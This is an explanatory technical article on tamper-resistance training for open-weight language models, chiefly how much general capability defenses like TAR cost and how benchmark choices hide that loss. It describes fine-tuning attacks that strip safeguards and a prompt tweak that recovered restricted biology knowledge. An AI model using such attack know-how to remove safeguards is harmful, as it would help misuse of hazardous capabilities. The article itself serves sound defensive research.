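# General capability loss in language models trained for tamper resistance

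## What tamper-resistance training does and how capability loss is measured

Tamper-resistance training is a family of methods for making a language model's safeguards harder to remove after its weights are published. The weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that determine the model's behavior, and developers set them by training the model on text. A model with published weights is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and change it. People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which is a further and much shorter round of training on new examples. A handful of fine-tuning steps on harmful examples can be enough to remove ordinary safeguards. Tamper-resistance training often also makes the model worse at tasks unrelated to the safeguard, such as mathematics, general knowledge or writing, even before anyone tampers with it.

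### Why the safeguard has to sit in the weights

A company that runs a model on its own machines can protect it with defenses outside the model, such as filtering prompts and answers, watching accounts for misuse, and withdrawing a faulty version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* why the company can't rely on these defenses once the weights are public. Whoever runs the model can switch the filter off, and no central party sees the prompts. Release is also irreversible. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads when the paper was written.

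Tampering can affect closed models too. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) note that thieves could steal and leak confidential weights, and that companies selling fine-tuning as a service let customers alter a closed model much as they could an open one.

Nobody in this literature promises a permanent safeguard. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced tampering attack resistance (TAR), assumes an attacker with full access to the weights but a limited budget, for example 500 fine-tuning steps. Someone who could afford a large fraction of the original training cost could train an unsafeguarded model from scratch. Casper and colleagues say the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning onerous. They report that, in outside tests, state-of-the-art methods resist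 only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and that methods that do resist tampering tend to reduce a model's general knowledge and fluency considerably.

### Why one score is not enough

Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could easily make a model highly resistant to tampering by overwriting its weights with noise. Fine-tuning would have no dangerous ability to restore, but the model would be useless. They therefore judge a defense on both safety after an attack and capability at release, and both scores should be high. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) also require capability in *Representation Noising*, where they call this requirement stability.

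The noise example is extreme, but milder versions are the main concern. A defense that destroys a third of a model's general capability may look more resistant partly because of that loss, so a resistance figure is nearly impossible to interpret without a capability figure.

Capability loss here means the undefended model's score minus the defended model's score, both measured before any attack. Changes in the model's abilities during an attack are a separate quantity and matter mostly to the attacker. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs many attacks against many models, accepts an attack as successful only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on a general test. Without that limit, the benchmark's search for the most harmful attack settings could end in ruined models. For example, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the test while appearing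 highly harmful. The attack caused that drop, so it doesn't count as capability loss from a defense.

### The training objective

Most of these methods share a form. During training, the developer adjusts the weights θ to make a weighted sum of two losses as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = \lambda_{\text{resist}} \, L_{\text{resist}}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

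The resistance loss is small when the safeguard holds. TAR computes it on a copy of the model that has just undergone a simulated fine-tuning attack. In representation noising (RepNoise), this loss has two parts. One pushes the model's internal activations on harmful text towards random noise, and the other makes the model worse at predicting that text. The retain loss is small when the model still predicts ordinary text well. The developer computes it on a retain set, a sample of data representing what the model should keep. The two multipliers λ set the balance between the losses. Raising only the resistance multiplier gives the safeguard more weight in each update and everything else less, which is one meaning of "defense strength".

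A retain term protects only the abilities that its sample exercises. If the retain set contains little step-by-step arithmetic, the total loss barely penalizes an update that ruins that skill. Predicting the next word of sensible text is also easier than generating such text from scratch, so a low retain loss does not guarantee that the model can still generate it.

The resistance term depends on the kind of safeguard, and Tamirisa and colleagues work with two. Under knowledge restriction, the model should be unable to produce text about a hazardous subject, such as biological weapons, which the developer represents with a forget set. The safeguard works if the model answers questions about the subject incorrectly, even after fine-tuning. Under refusal, the model may well contain the knowledge but should decline harmful requests, and the measure is how often an attacker gets it to comply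 anyway. The two kinds overlap somewhat. For example, RepNoise targets harmful answers, as a refusal safeguard would, but it works by erasing information from the activations.

### The tests

Three of the common benchmarks are multiple-choice. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from law to physics, and its full test has 14,042 questions with four options each. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor that requires more reasoning and offers up to ten options per question. WMDP has 3,668 questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, which test expert knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge but not itself hazardous.

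A knowledge-restriction safeguard aims for a low WMDP score. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on a defense that deceives attackers, instead uses the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, along with MMLU, to check how much knowledge the model retains. A 20-point drop on WMDP would therefore be a success for a knowledge-restriction safeguard but collateral harm for the deception defense.

In other tests, the model has to write its answer. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, which a model normally solves by writing out several steps before the final number. HumanEval consists of short programming tasks, and the evaluator runs the model's code against a set of tests. MT-Bench consists of multi-turn conversations, and another language model grades the responses on a ten-point scale.

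Perplexity, which requires no test questions, measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A perplexity of 4 corresponds to a choice among four equally likely tokens at each step. Researchers can compute a defended model's perplexity on normal text, where a rise means worse prediction. They can also run the defended model's output through a different model, as Qi and colleagues did with the older GPT-2, and treat high perplexity as a sign of garbled writing. This second use is only a proxy for fluency, because a page that keeps repeating one phrase is very easy to predict and can get an excellent score.

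Running all of these benchmarks on every model takes a lot of compute, so researchers may rely on one. Hossain and colleagues report only MMLU-Pro in their main experiments, using a sample of 560 questions. To justify this choice, they checked tampered models whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen by at least 10%, and found that scores on their tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. This is decent evidence that a large drop on MMLU-Pro comes with losses elsewhere. It does not show that a model with a steady MMLU-Pro score has kept its other capabilities, which is what a developer who reports a small loss needs to show.

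The number of test questions limits how small a capability loss a benchmark can detect. At an accuracy near 45%, a score from 560 questions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The standard error on the full MMLU is about 0.4 points, so even there a reported loss of a few tenths of a point is hard to distinguish from no loss.

### Reading the answer or reading the probabilities

There are two quite different ways to mark a multiple-choice test, and papers that print an "MMLU" score may have used either.

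In the method that takes less compute, the evaluator shows the model a question with its options and looks up the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token. The most likely letter counts as the answer, so the model doesn't generate any text. One letter is always the most likely, so even a badly broken model will score near 25%.

The alternative is to let the model write an answer and then extract its choice from the text. With this method the score can fall to zero, because answers that can't be parsed count as wrong. *TERM* (2026), a paper on a defense against jailbreak prompts, scored both MMLU and GSM8K from generated text.

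Scoring a model by its letter probabilities can give a very different result from scoring the answers it writes. Qi and colleagues tested an early TAR model on the biology part of WMDP. By letter probabilities it scored around 25%, as if the knowledge were gone. When they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format, it mostly wrote free text that did not begin with an answer letter. Once GPT-4o or human readers had extracted the answers, accuracy was above 45%, so the letter probabilities had badly understated what the model could do. The prompt changed along with the scoring, so scoring alone may not account for the whole increase, and a later version of the model did not show it.

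When measuring capability loss, the more worrying error is to miss damage to text generation, because a model can rank four answer letters sensibly and still be unable to write a coherent paragraph. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a defense adds a 1% chance at each token that the text goes irrecoverably wrong. A one-letter answer is barely affected, but a 100-token solution stays intact with probability 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Damage that looks trivial on MMLU scored by letter probabilities could therefore remove most of a model's GSM8K score, even if both tests are equally far from the safeguard's target.

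When a benchmark scores generated text, a model can lose marks for ignoring the required answer format as well as for answering wrongly. Hossain and colleagues separated these two causes for one defended model whose MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 27 points below the undefended model's. Format failures accounted for 8 of those points, and wrong answers for the rest.

### Correcting for chance

Raw percentages on a multiple-choice test also understate capability loss, because guessing earns points. If a hypothetical model falls from 65% to 55% on a four-option test, it loses 10 points, or about 15% of its original score. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model has fallen from 40 points above chance to 30, losing a quarter of its above-chance accuracy.

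In general, with accuracy *a* before the defense, *b* after it, and chance level *c*:

$$\text{share of above-chance accuracy lost} = \frac{a - b}{a - c}$$

The same result follows if we suppose that the model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly on the others. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. With *c* at 25%, an accuracy of 65% implies that *k* is about 53%, and 55% implies 40%, so *k* again falls by one quarter. The correction gives only a rough scale, because real models can often rule out one or two options on questions they can't answer.

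Correcting for chance matters most when comparing across tests. The same 10-point fall on a ten-option test is a loss of about 18% of above-chance accuracy, while GSM8K needs no correction because a guess is almost never right.

### Two candidate causes

Suppose that the loss is real, by whatever measure. It could have come about in two ways.

Collateral damage is capability loss that occurs because wanted abilities share representations or weights with the targeted ones. For example, a model that can no longer discuss dangerous viruses may also have trouble with harmless virology. Loss of this kind should be heavy on tasks closely related to the target, lighter on more distantly related tasks, and small or absent on unrelated ones.

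Unlearning research, which trains models to lose particular knowledge, illustrates that gradient. *RippleBench* (2025) tested versions of Llama 3 that had unlearned the biology material in WMDP, plotting their accuracy on other questions against distance from the target, measured by similarity in meaning. Accuracy dropped sharply near the target for every method and recovered further out for nearly all of them. Even on the closest questions, accuracy fell much less than on the WMDP questions themselves. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found a similar pattern on a tiny scale. After a small Llama model unlearned one simple fact, more distant facts showed less disruption, around 8%. Distance in that experiment was partly a matter of wording, though, since the effect carried over at about half strength to languages with a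 similar word for "is" and only weakly to Russian and Portuguese.

Optimization damage is capability loss that the training procedure would cause regardless of its target, for example through large or unstable updates. One likely source is gradient ascent, a common method that trains the model to predict harmful text *worse*. The usual prediction loss has no upper limit, so ascent has no natural stopping point. Rosati and colleagues warn that ascent can degrade language modeling overall, which is why they add a retain term, and Tamirisa and colleagues note that maximizing the prediction loss can make training diverge. If optimization damage explains a drop in capability, the drop should spread across unrelated tasks and be similar when the developer targets cybersecurity, or something harmless, instead of biology.

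Tamper-resistance training can cause both collateral damage near the restricted domain and broader capability loss, and the standard measurements are not ideal for separating the two. The TAR paper measures retain accuracy on MMLU without the subjects related to the restricted domain. This is a reasonable measure of what the model should keep, but it excludes the subjects where collateral damage should be worst, so a large fall in retain accuracy is already some evidence of a broader cause. A steep fall on GSM8K is hard to interpret because long written answers are fragile in either case. A clean comparison would keep the scoring method fixed and vary only how far the tested subject is from the restricted domain.

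## The re-evaluation that found TAR's reasoning and fluency had collapsed

Tamirisa and colleagues measured the capability of the knowledge-restriction version of TAR with MMLU alone. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues ran a broader set of tests on two TAR models that the developers had released. Both models had almost lost the ability to solve grade-school math problems, and they often wrote nonsense. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which reports these tests, is mostly about durability and concludes that modest changes to an attack could often bring the restricted knowledge back. The peer-reviewed version, published at ICLR 2025, covers the side effects in one paragraph, with the details in an appendix.

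TAR-Bio-v1 and TAR-Bio-v2 both started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model, and the developers used TAR to restrict knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They released v1 first, then v2 in October 2024 after finding a fault in the data used for v1.

### Seven benchmarks

Three of the seven tests are new here. MATH contains math problems much harder than those in GSM8K. BBH has 23 tasks that were particularly difficult for language models, and the model writes out its reasoning before answering. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and the score is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. Qi and colleagues ran every test five times on each model.

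| Benchmark | What the evaluator scores | Undefended | TAR v1 | TAR v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (%) | The most probable of four letters | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (%) | The final number in a written solution | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH (%) | The final answer in a written solution | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH (%) | The final answer after written reasoning | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (%) | Whether the written code passes its tests | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
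| MT-Bench (1–10) | Written replies, which GPT-4 Turbo grades | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | Written answers, which two other models judge | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |

The 95% confidence intervals are at most 2.6 points either side, so random variation between test runs can't explain the large falls. But the intervals cover only variation between runs of the same test on the same model. The MMLU interval is zero because looking up the probabilities gives the same result every time.

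The fall on MMLU is about 10 points, slightly less than the loss of about 13 points that the TAR developers themselves reported for their biosecurity model. Corrected for chance, v1 lost

$$\frac{65.7 - 55.7}{65.7 - 25} \approx 25\%$$

of its above-chance accuracy, and v2 lost about 26%. GSM8K needs no correction, and there the losses are 98% for v1 and 94% for v2. Someone who saw only the MMLU score would conclude that the model had lost a quarter of its ability. On grade-school math it had lost nearly all of it.

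Raw point losses are misleading on MATH too. Version 1 lost 16.6 points on both MATH and TruthfulQA, but the undefended model had a low MATH score to begin with, so the loss was 81% of its MATH score and 38% of its TruthfulQA score.

### Why the MMLU score fell so little

For MMLU, Qi and colleagues put five solved questions from the same subject before each new question and scored the answer by letter probabilities, so only the relative probabilities of the four letters matter. Suppose a damaged model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.4% and each of the other letters 0.1%, with the remaining 99.3% spread over irrelevant tokens. This still counts as a correct answer. If the same model had to write its answer by sampling from those probabilities, it would almost certainly write something irrelevant, and would then predict the next token from text that includes it.

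TAR's training objective makes this kind of damage plausible. For knowledge restriction, the resistance loss rewards high entropy after a simulated attack, which pushes the attacked model to spread its probability on forget-set text as evenly as possible over the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. If this effect partly carries over to ordinary text before any attack, the four answer letters could keep their order while most of the probability goes to irrelevant tokens. Qi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the outputs they print look a lot like what it would produce.

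One sample is v2's answer to a GSM8K question about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. It begins "Janet lays 16oman20gain freshduckewnacre/cart" and continues with scraps of words and programming code. The symbol that should introduce the final number appears partway through, but more nonsense follows it. A sample from BBH breaks down more gradually, from a readable sentence to broken English to fragments from many languages.

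Even a small failure rate per token could produce scores like these. Version 2 kept about 6% of the undefended model's GSM8K score, and a failure rate of about 2.7% per token would be enough to cause that drop if solutions were 100 tokens long.

The BBH scores also suggest that v1's trouble lies largely in producing a usable answer. Many BBH tasks offer a fixed list of options, sometimes only yes and no, so a model that guessed at random in the right format would score far above v1's 3.4%. It is therefore hard to tell how much reasoning ability v1 lost. A model that can't write down intermediate steps will fail GSM8K and BBH even if it could otherwise solve the problems, so the scores don't separate a loss of reasoning from a loss of fluency. They also don't separate garbled answers from readable ones in the wrong format, as Hossain and colleagues later did for one defended model on MMLU-Pro.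 These distinctions matter for finding the cause, though hardly for someone who wants to use the model.

Qi and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that a model produces repetitive or nonsensical text for many different inputs. They credit *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) with the same observation about TAR models. *Booster* comes from a second research group and presents a related, competing defense that simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning during training.

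### Text generation did not fail everywhere

The explanation so far doesn't fit the MT-Bench results very well. That test also requires coherent text, over whole conversations, but the score fell only from 6.8 to 5.6 for v1 and 5.3 for v2. The lowest possible grade is 1, so v1 and v2 lost roughly 21% and 26% of the original 5.8 points above the minimum, which is close to the loss on MMLU.

One possible reason is the prompt format. The evaluators used Llama 3's chat format, which marks text as coming from the user or the model, for MT-Bench and TruthfulQA, and plain text for GSM8K, BBH and HumanEval. TAR's retain set includes Magpie-Align, a collection of instructions and replies, so the retain loss may have protected chat-style writing better than other kinds. But prompt format can be only part of the reason, because the MATH questions were also in chat format and the MATH score still fell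 by about 80%.

The models' replies to harmful requests are further evidence that they could still write readable text in a chat. SORRY-Bench has 450 harmful instructions that a model should refuse. The undefended model complied with 22% of them, v1 with 58% and v2 with 32%. On HEx-PHI, a similar set of 330 instructions, an answer counts as harmful only if GPT-4 gives it the worst possible grade. The share of harmful answers was 4% for the undefended model, 30% for v1 and 19% for v2. GPT-4 would not give that grade to pure gibberish, so a good part of v1's chat output must have been intelligible.

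Training meant to restrict one kind of dangerous knowledge also made the model more willing to help with other kinds of harm, an awkward side effect for a safety method. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR partly erased the model's earlier refusal training, much as ordinary fine-tuning can.

### One token at the start of the prompt

Llama 3 has a special token that marks the beginning of a text, and only some evaluation software adds it to the prompt. The TAR models' scores depended heavily on whether it was added, so Qi and colleagues ran the tests both ways and put the better score in their main table. The undefended model scored about the same either way on most tests, and its largest gap was about 6 points, on TruthfulQA. The results for v2 were as follows.

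| Prompt for v2 | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | BBH | HumanEval | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the opening token | 54.7 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Without it | 55.0 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 24.9 | 21.1 | 2.3 | 31.6 |

Adding one token lowers HumanEval from 21% to zero but changes MMLU by only 0.3 points. The MMLU score, measured this way, is therefore a poor indicator of whether the model can write.

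The second table also makes v2's scores in the first table look too generous, because no single prompt format achieves them all. With the opening token, v2 can hold a passable conversation but can't program at all, while without it v2 writes some working code but scores 2.3 on MT-Bench. (On MATH, the first table has the lower of the two scores, but they differ by only 0.3 points.) Developers measuring capability loss after this kind of training should probably test more than one prompt format and report the spread, since the best score can hide a complete failure in a format that people actually use.

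### Harmless questions about biology

None of the seven benchmarks specifically tests subjects close to the restricted one, so Qi and colleagues made BenignBio, a set of 100 basic biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the researchers checked by hand that none asked for knowledge useful for weapons. The average GPT-2 perplexity of the answers was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for v1 and 16.4 for v2. Version 2 answered some questions with strings of unrelated tokens.

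Perplexity is a crude measure of fluency because repetitive text can score low. In chat format without the opening token, v1's answers had a perplexity of 2.4, against 5.8 for the undefended model, more likely because v1 repeated itself than because TAR had made it more fluent. Repetition can also hide damage in an answer that is plainly broken. Asked to define enzymes, v2 produced a jumble of fragments and then the same numeral over and over, and the repetition would have lowered the perplexity of the whole answer.

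GPT-2's scores also don't measure whether a fluent answer is true, and a correct answer full of rare technical terms may look less probable than a vague one. The average doesn't show how many of the 100 answers were garbled, since a few very improbable answers can raise it as much as many slightly odd ones.

Still, v2's perplexity was far above the undefended model's in all four formats that Qi and colleagues tried. It ranged from 16.4 to 91.6, and the main comparison uses the lowest figure. The perplexity of v1 was higher than the undefended model's in two formats and lower in the other two, so these numbers don't establish that v1 had become worse at answering basic biology questions.

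The damage in v2 is less surprising given that the forget set Tamirisa and colleagues used contained very little that was specific to weapons. It included 7,558 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, that another language model had labeled as cellular biology, and 54,258 passages from a biology dataset called Camel AI Biology. Questions about microbiology and enzymes are harmless, but they fall well within what the developers trained the model to lose. Some of this damage may therefore have less to do with shared representations than with a forget set that was much broader than the dangerous knowledge it was meant to represent.

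### The contaminated retain data

The two versions differ because of a mistake in v1's retain set. This set combined the Magpie-Align conversations with 42,426 biology passages from the Pile that the labeling model had not classed as cellular biology. The developers later discovered that Magpie-Align contained a significant amount of forget-set material. During v1's training, the resistance loss therefore pushed the model to lose this knowledge while the retain loss pushed it to keep some of it.

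As a result, v1 had retained more biology knowledge than it appeared to. Adding just the opening token to the prompt raised its score on the biology part of WMDP from 24% to 40%, even with scoring by letter probabilities. v2 scored between 24% and 28% in every format.

Tamirisa and colleagues respond to the re-evaluation in an appendix to their updated paper. They acknowledge the contamination and report that the weakness no longer appeared after they cleaned the data and trained new models with the same method and settings. This answers the criticism that changing the prompt could recover the restricted knowledge. The appendix does not cover the scores on GSM8K and the other reasoning tests, or the garbled text. Elsewhere in the updated paper, they acknowledge a trade-off between robustness and capability, which they measure with MMLU, but their abstract still describes TAR as "preserving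 benign capabilities." That description is hard to defend for a model whose success rate on grade-school math problems fell from 74% to about 5%.

### What the two versions suggest about the cause

Cleaning the data worsened answers to harmless biology questions, which are close to the target, with perplexity rising from 5.0 to 16.4 in the main comparison. On tasks far from the target, BBH rose from 3.4% to 24.9% and HumanEval from 4.0% to 21.1%. GSM8K and MATH stayed very low, while MMLU and MT-Bench fell slightly.

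The change in the biology answers is consistent with collateral damage. Once the retain set stopped protecting forget-set material, the model lost more of the harmless knowledge around it. Collateral damage explains the change on BBH and HumanEval less well. If the model had become bad at programming because programming shares representations with biology, removing biology more thoroughly should have made its programming worse, but its programming improved. This suggests that optimization damage was the main cause of the losses far from biology.

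The contamination may have contributed to that damage. With similar text in both sets, the two losses would have pushed the same weights in opposite directions, and the resulting updates could have disturbed unrelated abilities. Cleaning the data would have removed the conflict, which would explain the partial recovery. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on these models.

A change in the training mixture could also explain the recovery. Removing the biology conversations from the retain set may have made code and step-by-step reasoning a larger share of v2's training, which could raise BBH and HumanEval scores directly, regardless of what had lowered them. The recovery also depends on the prompt, since v2 scores about zero on both tests when the opening token is present.

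A more basic problem is that each version comes from a single training run. The re-evaluation repeated the tests five times but not the training, so it didn't measure how much two TAR models trained on identical data would differ. A 20-point difference between two unstable models might be partly due to chance.

Even if the difference is real, the two models have the same target and training method, so comparing them can't show whether the target or the method caused both to collapse on GSM8K and MATH. Testing this would require keeping the method and changing the target, for example to cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues couldn't do that because the developers had released only biosecurity models. BenignBio also has no matching set of easy questions about other subjects, such as history or geography, so it can't show whether v2's answers about biology were more garbled than its answers about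 everything else.

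## How TAR's loss changes with its strength and its training stages

The two released models differ in several ways, so it is hard to trace their capability losses to any one part of TAR. In an appendix to the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time. They varied the weight on the resistance loss and left out each of TAR's two training stages in turn. All of these runs started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and restricted biosecurity knowledge. The only capability score in these comparisons is retain accuracy on MMLU, which may understate the loss in capability, as it did for the released models.

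### The cost of a higher resistance weight

Tamirisa and colleagues kept the weight on the retain loss at 1 and compared resistance weights of 1 and 4. Their final biosecurity model uses 4. The right-hand column below is accuracy on the biosecurity part of WMDP after real fine-tuning attacks, averaged over the attacks, so a lower number means more resistance.

| Model | Retain accuracy (%) | Biosecurity accuracy after attack (%) |
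|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.3 | 70.5 |
| TAR, weight 1 | 62.5 | 39.9 |
| TAR, weight 4 | 54.7 | 35.2 |

Dividing the retain accuracy lost by the resistance gained gives a price for each increase in strength. Going from no defense to weight 1 cost

$$\frac{67.3 - 62.5}{70.5 - 39.9} = \frac{4.8}{30.6} \approx 0.16$$

points of retain accuracy per point of resistance. Going from weight 1 to weight 4 cost

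$$\frac{62.5 - 54.7}{39.9 - 35.2} = \frac{7.8}{4.7} \approx 1.7$$

points, or about ten times as much.

Tamirisa and colleagues describe the gain from the higher weight as nearly 10%, but here it is 4.7 points. Their description seems to be left over from an earlier version of the paper, in which accuracy after attack fell from 40.8% at weight 1 to 31.3% at weight 4. In that version, retain accuracy at weight 4 was 54.9%, so the higher weight reduced retain accuracy by about 0.8 points rather than 1.7.

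After the revision, the two models being compared may also differ in their training data. Retain accuracy at weight 1 is 62.5% in both versions, which suggests that the developers retrained only the weight-4 model after cleaning the data. If so, the revised figures compare a weight-1 model trained on contaminated data with a weight-4 model trained on clean data.

The retain accuracy lost per point taken off the attacker's score rises partly because of the scale. Guessing scores 25% on WMDP, so a defense has less room to lower the attacker's score as it nears that level. One way to adjust for this is to count how many times the defense halves the attacker's accuracy above chance. In the revised figures, retain accuracy falls by about 3 points per halving up to weight 1 and by about 14 points per halving between weights 1 and 4. In the earlier version, it falls by about 3 and 6 points. The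 loss per halving rises in every version of this calculation, but by anywhere from less than twofold to about tenfold.

Results at weights 1 and 4 alone don't show how the capability loss changes between them. It might grow steadily, or most of it might appear suddenly at some point where training becomes unstable. A weight of 2 might give nearly all of the resistance with much less capability loss, but Tamirisa and colleagues do not report one. There is also only one model at each weight. The biosecurity test has 1,273 questions, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the 4.7-point gain could easily be a few points larger or smaller.

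A TAR model with a resistance weight of zero would still go through TAR's first training stage, which hides the restricted knowledge without simulating any attacks, and then hundreds of steps of training on the retain set, so the undefended model isn't a true zero point for the curve either. Without a zero-weight model for comparison, the drop in capability from the undefended model to weight 1 combines the effect of the resistance loss with the effects of everything else in the training.

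### Longer simulated attacks

Developers can also strengthen TAR by simulating longer attacks during training. Tamirisa and colleagues tried 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each model with 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on unseen biology text. Longer simulated attacks tended to keep the attacker's prediction loss high for longer. They chose 64 steps to balance resistance against the computation required. They don't give retain accuracy for the four lengths, so the capability loss from this extra resistance is unknown.

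A finer comparison exists for a different defense. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which makes long simulated attacks cheaper by reusing them. PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for several hundred steps and records the total change in the weights, called the attack vector δ. It then trains the original model for up to 1,000 steps with that same vector, so that the model would still give safe answers if an attacker moved its weights by δ. The loss is

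$$L(\theta) = \alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where *L*-safe measures how badly the model predicts safe responses, and α sets how much the attacked copy counts relative to the model that the developer will release.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps improved resistance quickly, and lengthening it further helped less. Raising α from 0.1 to 1 also improved resistance steadily, while accuracy on GSM8K stayed stable over a wide range of α. However, these GSM8K scores don't measure capability at release, because the evaluators first fine-tuned the model on 800 GSM8K training examples mixed with 200 harmful ones, which could have helped the model recover from any earlier damage.

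At α = 1, the released model also sometimes wrote incoherent text. A likely reason is that the formula's second term disappears, so training improves only the shifted weights θ + δ, which nobody will release, and nothing ensures that the released weights θ still work. Measurements during training fit this explanation, because at high α the shifted weights predicted safe responses much better than the released weights did. This is a fairly clear case of optimization damage, since it could happen whatever the attack data contained. The result doesn't carry over directly to TAR, which has a separate retain loss for the released weights, but it shows how a defense can damage a model when set to its maximum strength.

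*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* also includes a run of TAR as a defense for refusals, but only at a resistance weight of 4. Tamirisa and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 for refusals, so the run may not represent TAR's refusal version well. It also adds no data to the biosecurity curve.

### Leaving out a training stage

TAR trains in two stages. The first, Random Mapping, assigns a fixed random vector to each token and trains the model so that its activations on forget-set text point along those vectors in every layer. A retain term protects the model's behavior on ordinary text. This stage hides the restricted knowledge. Only the second stage, adversarial training, simulates attacks, and it runs for 750 steps.

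The figures below, from the earlier version of the paper, show the effect of each stage alone.

| Training | Retain accuracy (%) | Loss (points) | Biosecurity accuracy after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Mapping only | 59.7 | 7.6 | 59.4 |
| Adversarial training only | 62.5 | 4.8 | 46.9 |
| Both stages | 54.9 | 12.4 | 31.3 |

The separate losses of 7.6 and 4.8 points add up to 12.4, the same as the loss from both stages together. In the revised paper, the full model scores 54.7%, a loss of 12.6 points, which is still very close to the sum. The simplest interpretation is that each stage causes its own loss and neither increases the other's.

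On this reading, about 60% of the loss comes from Random Mapping, a stage that was not meant to provide tamper resistance. It provides little by itself, since attacks brought the biosecurity score back to 59.4%. It is more useful when added to adversarial training, where it lowered the score after attack by another 15.6 points but also lowered retain accuracy by 7.6 points.

Random Mapping's loss also looks too large to be mostly a side effect of removing hazardous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues tested RMU, an unlearning method that likewise pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random direction, but at one layer rather than all of them. Before any attack, RMU brought biosecurity accuracy down to 31.2%, close to Random Mapping's 27.3%, but its retain accuracy was 65.8%, a loss of only 1.5 points. LLMU, another unlearning method, reached 29.9% with a loss of 1.8 points. If losing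 this biology knowledge necessarily harmed other subjects, all three methods should have had similar losses. Attacks recovered slightly less of the knowledge after Random Mapping, so it may have changed the model more deeply, but most of its extra loss probably comes from the way it trains the model.

### Why the losses do not simply add

At a lower resistance weight, the losses from the separate stages no longer add up to the total loss. Retain accuracy is 59.7% after Random Mapping alone and 62.5% after the full procedure at weight 1. (Adversarial training alone also scores 62.5%, but that is a different model.) Accuracy rose by 2.8 points during the adversarial stage at weight 1, whereas at weight 4 it fell by about 5 points from the same starting point.

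The retain loss is the most likely source of this repair. It rewards accurate prediction of ordinary text and penalizes the model when its activations on that text differ from those of a reference model. When Tamirisa and colleagues removed the activation penalty, retain accuracy dropped from 54.9% to 49.6%. They are inconsistent about which model is the reference. Their algorithm uses the original model, so the penalty would pull the activations directly back towards their undamaged state. Their equation instead uses the model after Random Mapping, so the penalty would preserve the earlier damage and the repair would have to come from the prediction part of the loss.

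A short calculation shows how the same training could repair a model at one weight and damage it at another. The gradient of a loss lists how the loss would change with a small increase in each of the model's weights, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Call the two gradients *g*-resist and *g*-retain. For a small step of size η, the retain loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{retain}} \approx -\eta\left(\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert g_{\text{retain}}\rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{resist}}\; g_{\text{retain}}\cdot g_{\text{resist}}\right)$$

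The squared term is never negative, so training on the retain set always pushes the retain loss down. The product of the two gradients is negative when they conflict, meaning that on balance a change that improves resistance makes the model worse at ordinary text. In that case the retain loss goes up once

$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{resist}}}{\lambda_{\text{retain}}} > \frac{\lVert g_{\text{retain}}\rVert^2}{-\,g_{\text{retain}}\cdot g_{\text{resist}}}$$

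The damage outweighs the repair only above this threshold. The TAR results are consistent with a threshold between 1 and 4 for most of the training. The calculation is only a rough one, because the gradients change constantly and TAR's optimizer, a variant of AdamW, rescales each update. Because of this rescaling, multiplying both weights by ten would also change very little. The effect depends mostly on the ratio between them, so a higher resistance weight does harm partly by reducing the repair's share of each update.

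### Blocking the conflict

If conflicting gradients cause much of the loss, removing the conflict should let a model gain resistance with less loss. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, tested this with a technique they call disruption masking. It updates a weight to remove unwanted knowledge only when the update has the same direction as the one favored by a running average of retain gradients.

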